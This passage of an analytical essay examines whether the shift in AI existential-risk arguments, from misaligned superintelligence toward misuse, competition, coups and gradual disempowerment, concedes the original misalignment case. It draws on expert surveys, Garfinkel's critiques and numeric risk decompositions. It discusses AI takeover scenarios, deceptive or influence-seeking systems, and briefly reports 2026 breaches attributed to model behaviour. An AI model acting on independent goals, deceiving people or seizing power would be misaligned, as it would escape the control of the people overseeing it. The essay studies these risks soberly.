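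The scenario doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capability or a mistake in programming an AI's goals. It is an early account of value erosion, and *Superintelligence* returns to it in a chapter on worlds with many competing powers. It isn't quite about human-directed AI, since the competitors are digital minds. But it shows that Bostrom, the best-known advocate of the misalignment argument, was already worried about competition before he wrote the book.

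A commenter on Adamczewski's essay found exceptions to the shift away from concerns based on sudden growth. One early concern, whether an AI could keep its values stable while rewriting itself, has nothing to do with sudden growth. Arms races, a newer concern, partly depend on people expecting a sudden jump that would give the first developer a large advantage. Karnofsky also discussed misuse in 2016, well before most of the essays that are supposed to mark the change.

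These texts suggest that the newer arguments became more prominent and more detailed between 2014 and 2020, but that few of them were new.

### Changed minds and new arrivals

The reasons people in a field give for worrying about AI can change as new people join, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 80 of a field's 100 researchers worry mainly about misalignment. If another 300 join and 90 of them share this worry, the share falls from 80 per cent to about 43 per cent.

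The commenter who found exceptions to Adamczewski's account also suggested that the community concerned with existential risk may have changed whom it counted as members. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI, but the community didn't count them as members then. By 2019 it was more likely to. If so, the mix of views in the community could have changed without any existing member changing their mind.

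Some leading figures kept the original concern. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists people who have written favourably about the argument that capable AIs with bad goals will come to control the future. They include Bostrom in 2014, Christiano in 2021, Ajeya Cotra in 2023 and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, in 2024. Christiano still worried about misaligned AI, though he had changed his account of how it would cause a catastrophe.

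Other people may never have believed the assumption they seemed to give up. A reader of Adamczewski's essay suspected that many of those who talked about a discontinuity thought it less than 50 per cent likely, but prepared for it because the result would be so bad. Suppose someone thinks a discontinuity is 20 per cent likely and would lead to catastrophe half the time. That 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is more than enough to justify a career spent reducing it. If she later lowers her estimate of a discontinuity to 2 per cent, the risk falls to 1 per cent, and she might reasonably move to work on war or misuse without ever having expected a discontinuity.

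The largest group of newcomers arrived in 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement in a July 2023 poll, and about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

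The sentence doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction, so a person who fears engineered viruses and a person who fears a rogue superintelligence could both sign it. The signatures are good evidence that concern had spread, but we can learn very little from them about what people were concerned about.

### What researchers said in surveys

Early surveys don't help with this either, because they asked only how likely a catastrophe was, not how it would happen. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in the more speculative fields put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, while people in ordinary technical AI research put it at around 7 per cent.

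For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote in August 2020 to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100 per cent probability among five scenarios and "other". The scenarios were a superintelligence with hostile goals, the two kinds of failure in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a war that AI had made possible or made worse, and deliberate misuse.

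Collectively, respondents rated all the scenarios about equally likely. An exactly equal split would have given each about 17 per cent. Hostile superintelligence and Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which both require AI with aims of its own, would together have received a third. War, misuse and the pursuit of badly chosen measures, which could all happen with obedient AI, would have received half.

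But few individuals held this balanced view. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports strong opinions and considerable disagreement. If one researcher gives 90 per cent to misuse and another gives 90 per cent to superintelligence, their average looks moderate even though neither agrees with it. The scenarios also overlap, and Clarke and colleagues warned readers to treat the figures only as a rough guide. The question assumed that a catastrophe had already happened, so the answers are compatible with a total risk of 1 per cent or 50 per cent. The survey shows that by 2020 many specialists took seriously routes to catastrophe other than a hostile superintelligence, but without a similar survey from 2014, it can't show how many had changed their minds.

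The 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues surveyed a wider group of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. About 45 per cent of those who named an employer worked at universities, and only 4 per cent at frontier AI companies. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The table gives the average severity of each risk on a scale of 1 to 5, and the experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm with current practices and with sensible, affordable precautions.

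| Risk | Average severity | Catastrophe, current practices | Catastrophe, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

Misalignment ranks below competition and the centralisation of power in average severity, but its chance of catastrophe is level with that of competition and only slightly below that of centralisation. The uncertainty is larger than these gaps, since the 95 per cent interval for competition runs from 12.0 to 21.6 per cent. The experts seem to have thought that precautions would help more with competition than with the centralisation of power. One explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to benefit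 from it, which makes the concentration of power hard to reverse by technical means.

The categories also make misalignment look less important than it may be. Saeri and colleagues define dangerous capabilities to include harm from misaligned systems, and they define competition partly by the chance that hurried developers will release unsafe systems. An expert who feared that a race would produce a power-seeking AI could therefore have recorded that fear under misalignment, dangerous capabilities or competition. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 125 were eligible to rate misalignment and 68 to rate competition. When everyone chose three main concerns from the whole list, 23.5 per cent included the centralisation of power, and misalignment again missed the top five.

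The two surveys can't be read as a trend because their questions differed. Clarke and colleagues asked safety and governance researchers about existential catastrophe at any time, whereas the later panel considered a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030. Someone who expects a hostile superintelligence in 2040 would rate that risk high in the 2020 survey and close to zero in the 2025 one.

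### Misalignment in the foreground again

Since 2025, laboratories and public bodies have put more emphasis on misalignment. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan treats misalignment and misuse as main sources of severe harm, and leaves structural risks largely to others. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both attributed that year's breaches to their models' behaviour as well as to poor precautions. The UK AI Security Institute has tested how models behave when an exercise gives them real internet access. The experts in the Delphi study answered before any of the 2026 incidents became public, and might now rank misalignment higher.

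Some longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, seem to have moved the other way, towards worrying about extreme concentrations of power. This is one writer's impression, from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, but it fits the appearance in 2025 of detailed work on coups and disempowerment. As a reason to resist the shift, the post suggests that a misaligned AI is more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction, because humans usually have goals for which other humans are useful.

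People still often argue in public about the questions that the discontinuity assumption was meant to settle. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, and much less in their values or their view of present facts.

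One comparison in the study is between the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects advances to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and people to develop countermeasures as they go. Yampolskiy thinks there will be no second chance after an existential failure. Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement to how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. The study's material comes from the guests of a single podcast, so it is better evidence about well-known speakers than about researchers in general.

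## Whether the change concedes the misalignment argument

A person who once feared a disobedient superintelligence and now mainly fears dictators and arms races may have found additional dangers, or may have lost an argument and kept its conclusion. To tell which, we have to separate three claims that people often accept or reject together:

- The risk claim: AI poses an existential risk.
- The goals claim: it does so through systems with independent goals.
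- The priority claim: alignment research is the most important response.

A researcher who becomes convinced that AI will always do what its operators want has to give up the goals claim. She can keep the risk claim if she thinks people with obedient AI could still cause extinction or some other permanent loss. The priority claim loses its main support, because alignment research tries to make AI do what people intend, and she expects AI to do that anyway.

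Few people are that certain. More often, someone decides that independent goals are less likely than they once thought, which weakens the goals claim without refuting it. The effect on the other two claims then depends on how likely and how preventable the remaining dangers are.

The risk claim also depends on what "existential" means. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain that both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose reserving "existential risk" for extinction, since that is what most people arguing about AI have in mind. A permanent dictatorship whose subjects survived wouldn't support the risk claim under their definition, but it might under the broader one, which includes any permanent destruction of humanity's potential. So a writer who switches from arguing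 about killer machines to arguing about dictators may be changing the conclusion as well as the reasons for it.

### Garfinkel's doubts about the original argument

In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the usual story of an AI catastrophe. One system leaps far ahead of every other, its makers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in ways they never intended. In the standard toy example, a factory owner tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns all the world's resources into paperclips. Garfinkel doubted the sudden leap. He also thought the story was wrong to have developers build a brilliant system before choosing its goal, because in machine learning they choose the feedback first and the system's abilities develop under it.

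This matters because bad goals may show up early. Two years later, in the online question-and-answer thread *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel gave the example of a house-cleaning robot that its developers reward only for removing dust. They would notice their mistake, probably before the robot had learned to use a door handle, and certainly long before it could take over the world.

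He also questioned the idea that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a face, but developers can train a system to do it.

Garfinkel objects to how people use instrumental convergence. Most possible goals might give a superintelligence reasons to seize power, but engineers don't pick goals at random. In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he pointed out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If an aeroplane had ten windows, each open or closed, 1,023 of the 1,024 arrangements would have at least one open. We still expect aeroplanes to fly with their windows closed, because the people who build them want that.

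Garfinkel later clarified that he didn't think the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses were false as usually stated, but thought they came nowhere near establishing a high level of risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about the limits of a desire for power. A state may seek power without wiping out its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. They consider it an open question exactly how strong instrumental convergence arguments are.

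A reader of the thread used one of Garfinkel's own points to object that, if goals and abilities develop together, developers might know exactly which goals they want and still be able to build only systems with different ones. Garfinkel replied that hardly anyone would have a reason to release a system that was obviously going to destroy them. This seems right about obvious cases, but another reader worried about less obvious ones, such as a system that chooses what Facebook's users see. Garfinkel thought such a system would have no long-run aims if it were trained to prolong single visits. The reader answered that Facebook has reason to train it on longer periods, because a user who spends hours in a furious argument today may stay away for months.

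Garfinkel's optimism depended mostly on gradual progress. He told Lempel and colleagues that if AI systems tended to deceive people, we would see clumsy or harmless attempts before disastrous ones, and that people would then presumably not carry on regardless. The Hugging Face incident fits his prediction of warnings better than his hope that people would heed them, since OpenAI had an early sign of trouble in May and still didn't prevent the attack in July.

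By 2020 Garfinkel thought an existential accident was roughly ten times less likely than he had thought when he first read *Superintelligence*. His concern about other dangers from AI had grown, but not by enough to offset this. In the question thread he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, which he considered more than enough to justify a lot of work.

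### Why the change can look like a concession

Many of the newer arguments don't rely on the old premises. Davidson and colleagues' account of an AI-enabled coup doesn't use the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence or a treacherous turn, so proving or refuting them would make it no stronger or weaker. Confidence gained from Bostrom's book is therefore no reason to expect a coup. Someone who put the risk at 10 per cent because of misalignment, and now worries about coups instead, needs a new reason for that figure.

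In 2020, Garfinkel said that much of the newer case for misalignment risk came down to a few blog posts, and that he wouldn't feel comfortable asking people to spend millions of dollars or change careers on that basis. He said we would be worried if the case for climate change rested on a couple of blog posts and a book that many of its readers had moved away from.

Garfinkel's example was the debate about Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that Christiano was describing an ordinary principal-agent problem, like the one that arises when a mechanic recommends repairs your car doesn't need. He said that nothing in the economic literature suggests the problem gets worse when the mechanic is cleverer. Christiano replied, and then the exchange petered out. Garfinkel thought somebody should go through the literature before anyone treated the scenario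 as a main reason for spending money. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson later did some of this work, and the newer arguments are much more detailed, but people had already made large decisions by then.

Keeping a conclusion while its reasons change is suspicious. Garfinkel called this "justification drift" in 2018 and compared it to a car's warning light, which doesn't prove that the engine is broken but is a good reason to check. He listed several things that might keep people interested in AI whether or not the arguments were good. The subject is fun to talk about, and interest in it had become part of the culture of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Another was that people trying to influence the distant future must wait a very long time to learn whether they succeeded.

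Criticism from outside was weak too, because sceptical AI researchers rarely wrote detailed replies, though some good criticisms did exist. When a reader of the thread objected that people on the forum LessWrong had noticed many of the problems, Garfinkel agreed and named Hanson and Katja Grace as early critics. He was puzzled that they hadn't had more influence. One explanation he gave Lempel and colleagues was that readers who noticed a gap assumed an unpublished document already filled it.

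People may also keep worrying about a danger because it is too vague to test. Suppose they give each of two dangers a 10 per cent chance of being real, and a thorough study of either would show whether it is. If they can study only the better-defined danger, there is a 90 per cent chance that they will stop worrying about it. They will still give the vaguer one a 10 per cent chance, because nobody could test it. After years of this, a community may worry mostly about the dangers it understands least, even if everyone in it reasons well.

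Another reason to see the change as a concession is that the newer harms may be smaller. Garfinkel thought it plausible that AI would make war more likely, but he doubted that a war of middling size by historical standards would still matter to people many generations later. He was also sceptical about lock-in, the possibility that decisions about AI will permanently fix some feature of society. Apart from the major religions, few human choices have lasted for thousands of years, and it would have been hard to predict which of them would turn out well. Even a collapse might not be permanent. In the later thread, he noted that complex civilisations arose independently several times and that people eventually recovered from the fall of the Roman Empire.

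This historical evidence is less comforting about AI than about earlier technologies. Garfinkel himself suggested that values and institutions might be more stable in a world that AI largely runs. Still, people who have switched their focus to the newer dangers need to argue why an unusually stable regime would be permanent.

### Retreating to a weaker claim

Critics sometimes accuse advocates of AI safety of a motte-and-bailey. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* describes how someone who holds an interesting but vulnerable view retreats to a safer one when challenged, then returns to the first once the challenge has passed. The name comes from a kind of medieval castle with a pleasant but hard-to-defend courtyard, the bailey, beside a fortified mound, the motte.

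For example, a campaigner might write that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone. A critic asks why it would want to. The campaigner replies that terrorists could use AI to make a virus, and the critic accepts this. The next week, the campaigner repeats the original claim. The virus is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't explain why a superintelligence would want to kill everyone.

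The same thing can happen without anyone changing position. A researcher writes that AI might contribute to a catastrophe under certain conditions, a journalist leaves out the conditions, and a politician quotes the journalist. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* borrows the name "hedge drift" for this. Researchers who expect others to drop their caveats, and could easily prevent it, bear some responsibility even if everything they wrote was accurate.

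The charge can also concern policy. When a public statement about superintelligence collected signatures in 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that it was a prelude to giving global institutions a monopoly over the technology. Many signatories might not have wanted that. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* treats this as a reasonable worry and recommends that people seeking agreement on a simple statement also be open about what else they want. It credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rob Bensinger works, with mostly doing this, because MIRI says plainly that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres.

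To show that the field has retreated from the misalignment argument, a critic would have to find a person who switches between claims about misalignment and claims about coups, or an organisation that uses evidence about one danger to raise money for the other. If one researcher fears misalignment and another fears coups, neither has retreated.

### Why the change can be a broadening

Garfinkel compared his criticism to finding a false assumption in a published proof. Finding one doesn't show that the theorem is false, because the proof may work without the assumption or with a weaker one. He thought people should put a lot of resources into finding out whether the risk was real, without treating the matter as settled.

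One participant in the question thread went further, saying that the early theses were a rough picture that later writers made more precise, as happens in a young science. Garfinkel agreed that the intuition behind them had some merit. People may be unable to stop systems they create if those systems are more powerful than they are and have goals that differ from theirs in some subtle but important way. He found the same idea in *What failure looks like*, which doesn't depend on a sudden jump.

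However, this intuition is a simpler form of the goals claim. It connects older and newer arguments about misalignment, and it gives Christiano a good defence against the charge that he changed the subject. But it doesn't connect either set of arguments to a coup by a president with an obedient army. Garfinkel also offered a looser version, that today's safety problems will become more serious as AI gets more power and responsibility. That version includes ordinary accidents, but still not coups.

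The defence for misuse and structural risk has to be that they are separate routes to the same outcome. Swoboda and colleagues describe two main routes to extinction in the literature and emphasise that they rest on different assumptions. Writers who worry about AI that pursues its own goals typically assume AGI or superintelligence, but accidents and misuse may require much less. In one experiment they cite, researchers used a system designed to find new medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. That experiment would still be a concern if superintelligence were impossible. Dafoe made the same point when he called a misaligned superintelligence a sufficient but not a necessary condition for existential risk.

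Several routes can add up to a substantial risk even if each is unlikely. Ten independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each give about a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one occurs. But if the ten are only five scenarios described differently by different writers, the chance is 4.9 per cent. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo complained that it often isn't clear which assumptions the arguments share. He also thought quality mattered much more than quantity, since anybody can make up weak arguments and a single strong one outweighs them all.

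Some of the supposedly new material was there from the beginning. A reader who had taken part in the early debates told Ngo that people wanted a single system in charge partly because they expected competition among many systems to end badly. The original story also requires somebody to build and release a dangerous AI despite the warnings, and competition is an obvious reason they would. A writer who now focuses on competition may be describing that step in more detail. If so, she hasn't conceded the goals claim, because competition matters to her mainly for what it leads people to release.

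Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still defend the original argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* restates the worry in modern terms. Training may leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn rewards, and these could lead to catastrophe once the system is more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. The essay takes this worry seriously but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate ability. People can doubt that doom is nearly certain and still take seriously the claim that AI may develop goals of its own.

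### New people, changed minds or changed emphasis

Ngo considered three explanations for the shift in arguments. New people may have joined because of the original arguments, disagreed with them, and developed their own. Some of the original advocates may have changed their minds. Or only the emphasis may have changed, because readers misunderstood the original arguments or the advocates had stressed some of their beliefs more than others. He thought none of this reflected badly on anyone. But he considered the first two explanations weak evidence against the importance of the field because, unlike a change of emphasis, they suggest that informed people found the original arguments less than convincing.

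The reader from the early debates objected that people in any field will sometimes disagree and change their minds, even if its subject is vitally important. He thought this counted against the field only if it happened more than one would expect if the subject were that important. Ngo answered that it had happened more than he had expected, so he had to lower his opinion of the original arguments a little, from superb to very good.

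Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start out giving the field's concern a 50 per cent chance of being justified. If it is justified, the chance of seeing a shift like this one is 60 per cent, and if it isn't, 80 per cent. After seeing the shift, we should put the probability that the concern is justified at 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43 per cent. The shift counts slightly against the field even though it was likely in either case. If it were equally likely in both cases, we would learn nothing from it about whether the concern is justified. Ngo is right that the evidence points against the field if the reasons given for unfounded concerns change more often than those given for well-founded ones, which seems likely but is hard to measure.

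It is also hard to tell which explanation is true. Garfinkel remembered a strong feeling, a few years before 2020, that AI was by far the most urgent problem and might arrive so soon that a doctorate in machine learning would take too long. He was confident that average views had changed since. Another participant in the thread mostly didn't remember it that way. He said nearly everyone he knew had held much the same opinions since 2017, and he attributed most of the difference to younger people with a background in machine learning who agreed more with Christiano than with MIRI.

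Rohin Shah, whom he had given as an example, replied that his own memories were closer to Garfinkel's. Shah also said the explanation had cause and effect reversed. He had worked on programming languages, and he and others moved into machine learning because they already disagreed with MIRI's approach. Someone else suggested that Garfinkel's memories might fit the San Francisco area better than Europe.

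Garfinkel was troubled that the evidence had hardly changed. Many of the arguments for gradual progress could have appeared ten years earlier, and some of them had. He thought people had made a mistake, either by not finding these arguments convincing in 2008 or by finding them convincing in 2018, but he wasn't sure which. He added that people's decisions might still have been about right, because so few were working on AI safety at the time that more money and attention were probably welcome.

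### How much risk survives

The three claims can come apart numerically. Let D mean that AI stays human-directed, and suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 6 per cent if D is true and 20 per cent if it is false. The total risk is then

total risk = 6% × P(D) + 20% × (1 − P(D)),

where P(D) is the probability that D is true. If P(D) is 0.5, the total is 3 + 10 = 13 per cent. If new arguments raise P(D) to 0.9, the total is 5.4 + 2 = 7.4 per cent.

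The risk claim survives this change, since a 7.4 per cent risk would still be a terrible gamble with everybody's future. The goals claim is much weaker, because the part of the risk that comes from AI with independent goals falls from 10 percentage points to 2, or from about three-quarters of the total to about a quarter. Even these figures overstate the role of independent goals, because they attribute every catastrophe to those goals in a world where AI has them. People would misuse AI and fight wars in that world too. If those dangers accounted for 6 of the 20 per cent there as well, independent goals would be responsible for only 7 points before the change and 1.4 after it.

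The result depends heavily on the 6 per cent figure, which is also the number we know least about. The table shows how the result changes if that figure is wrong.

| Catastrophe if AI stays human-directed | Total risk if P(D) is 0.5 | Total risk if P(D) is 0.9 | Share from independent goals if P(D) is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 10.5% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 6% | 13% | 7.4% | 27% |
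| 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Suppose the true figure for obedient AI is 0.1 per cent. A person who moves from P(D) = 0.5 to P(D) = 0.9 should then become about five times less worried, and nearly all her remaining worry should still be about misalignment. If she says that she is as worried as ever, and mostly about misuse, she must think obedient AI is far more dangerous than that. The change in P(D) leaves the total risk the same only if the figure is 20 per cent. It therefore matters a great deal whether dictatorships and gradual disempowerment would really be permanent, and someone who doesn't address that question has given no reason to choose 6 per cent over 0.1.

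AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to this style of reasoning as a pretence of rigour that imitates mathematics in moral and political arguments. That is a fair complaint about anyone who presents 7.4 per cent as a finding. But the formula is still useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent, even though it doesn't establish any of the numbers. A campaigner who refuses to give numbers can still hold inconsistent beliefs, and other people will find the inconsistency harder to notice.

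### What becomes of alignment research

Comparing the sizes of the risks isn't enough to support the priority claim, because a smaller risk may be easier to reduce. For example, two research programmes might cost the same. One improves alignment and cuts the risk from AI with independent goals from 20 to 15 per cent. The other deals with misuse and conflict, and cuts the risk from human-directed AI from 6 to 5.4 per cent. If P(D) is 0.5, the alignment programme lowers the total risk by 2.5 percentage points and the other by 0.3. If P(D) is 0.9, the alignment programme lowers it by 0.5 points and the other by 0.54. The change in P(D) alone takes alignment research from being about eight times as valuable as the other programme to being slightly less valuable.

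If the second programme could manage only a twentieth, alignment would still be ahead. Garfinkel thought something like this might be true. He said that the more gradual progress is, the more important conflict and bad permanent outcomes become relative to misalignment. But misalignment is at least partly a technical problem, so enough research would probably solve it. Preventing the other dangers might require international institutions much stronger than any that have existed, and perhaps no amount of research could create them.

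He used the spread of farming to illustrate the difficulty. There is some evidence that people often preferred hunting and gathering, but groups that farmed gained an advantage, and the rest had to farm too or lose out. No single group could have prevented this. A risk is structural when better behavior by any one agent would leave it about the same, and that also makes it hard for a researcher to do anything about it.

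The calculation so far also assumes that research can't change P(D), but AI may stay human-directed only because people work on alignment. With the original figures, raising P(D) from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the total risk from 7.4 to 6.7 per cent, a larger reduction than either programme achieved. Somebody who expects AI to be obedient because alignment researchers will succeed can't cite that as a reason to stop funding them. Evidence that AI will be obedient by default would be a better reason for cutting back. P(D) could also fall, for instance if competition led companies to check their systems less.

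People who have shifted their concern to misuse and structural risk can therefore still defend a version of the priority claim, but they need a new argument for it. That argument has to include some view about why AI would stay under human direction and what people could do about the remaining dangers.

### When a change of argument is legitimate

Suppose that in 2015 a researcher asked a foundation for money because she thought misaligned superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. In 2026 she asks for the same amount, and her application is about coups. The foundation could reasonably expect three things of her:

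1. She sets out the new argument in full, including the steps that lead from a coup to a permanent loss.
2. She estimates the size of the new risk afresh and doesn't carry over the old 10 per cent.
3. She says what has become of her earlier claim, and either defends it or withdraws it.

If she does all this and still defends the earlier claim, she has broadened her case. If she withdraws it, she has openly conceded the goals claim but may still be right about the risk claim. She is equivocating if she keeps the 10 per cent in the application without giving a new reason for it, or goes back to superintelligence whenever the foundation asks a hard question about coups.

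A new argument should meet these conditions before it replaces an old one as a reason for spending large sums. Not every blog post has to meet them, because a short piece can rely on a longer one by somebody else, and people may draw attention to a danger before anyone has worked out its size. Garfinkel comes close to the open concession. He said which premises he no longer found convincing, lowered his estimate about tenfold, and still supported work on AI safety at that estimate. He also declined to encourage people to leave other good careers for it.

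Dafoe's 2020 essay is mostly a broadening. It meets the third condition, because Dafoe still wanted people to study misaligned superintelligence. It meets the second less well, because the only figures he gave for AI were Toby Ord's, which concern unaligned AI. The essay describes many ways competition could do harm but doesn't trace any of them to a permanent loss. It therefore supports more research on those dangers but gives little reason to believe they are as large as the risk Ord estimated.

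Krueger hasn't conceded the goals claim either, since much of the risk he calls structural could still come from out-of-control AI. He didn't show how he arrived at his claim that the "large majority" of existential risk is structural, which is understandable in a post he labelled as quick thoughts. A reader would be equivocating if they took the claim to mean that most of the risk would remain if AI were obedient, and then used it to argue against alignment research.

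*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, comes closest to meeting the first condition, because its account is detailed. It adds to the misalignment argument by claiming that solving alignment wouldn't be enough, so the goals claim can be judged separately. The size of the risk is again hard to establish, because Critch's 50 per cent and some of the paper's own worst outcomes depend partly on AI that nobody controls. To estimate the risk from obedient AI alone, Kulveit and colleagues would have to set those aside and show why the loss of influence would still be permanent.
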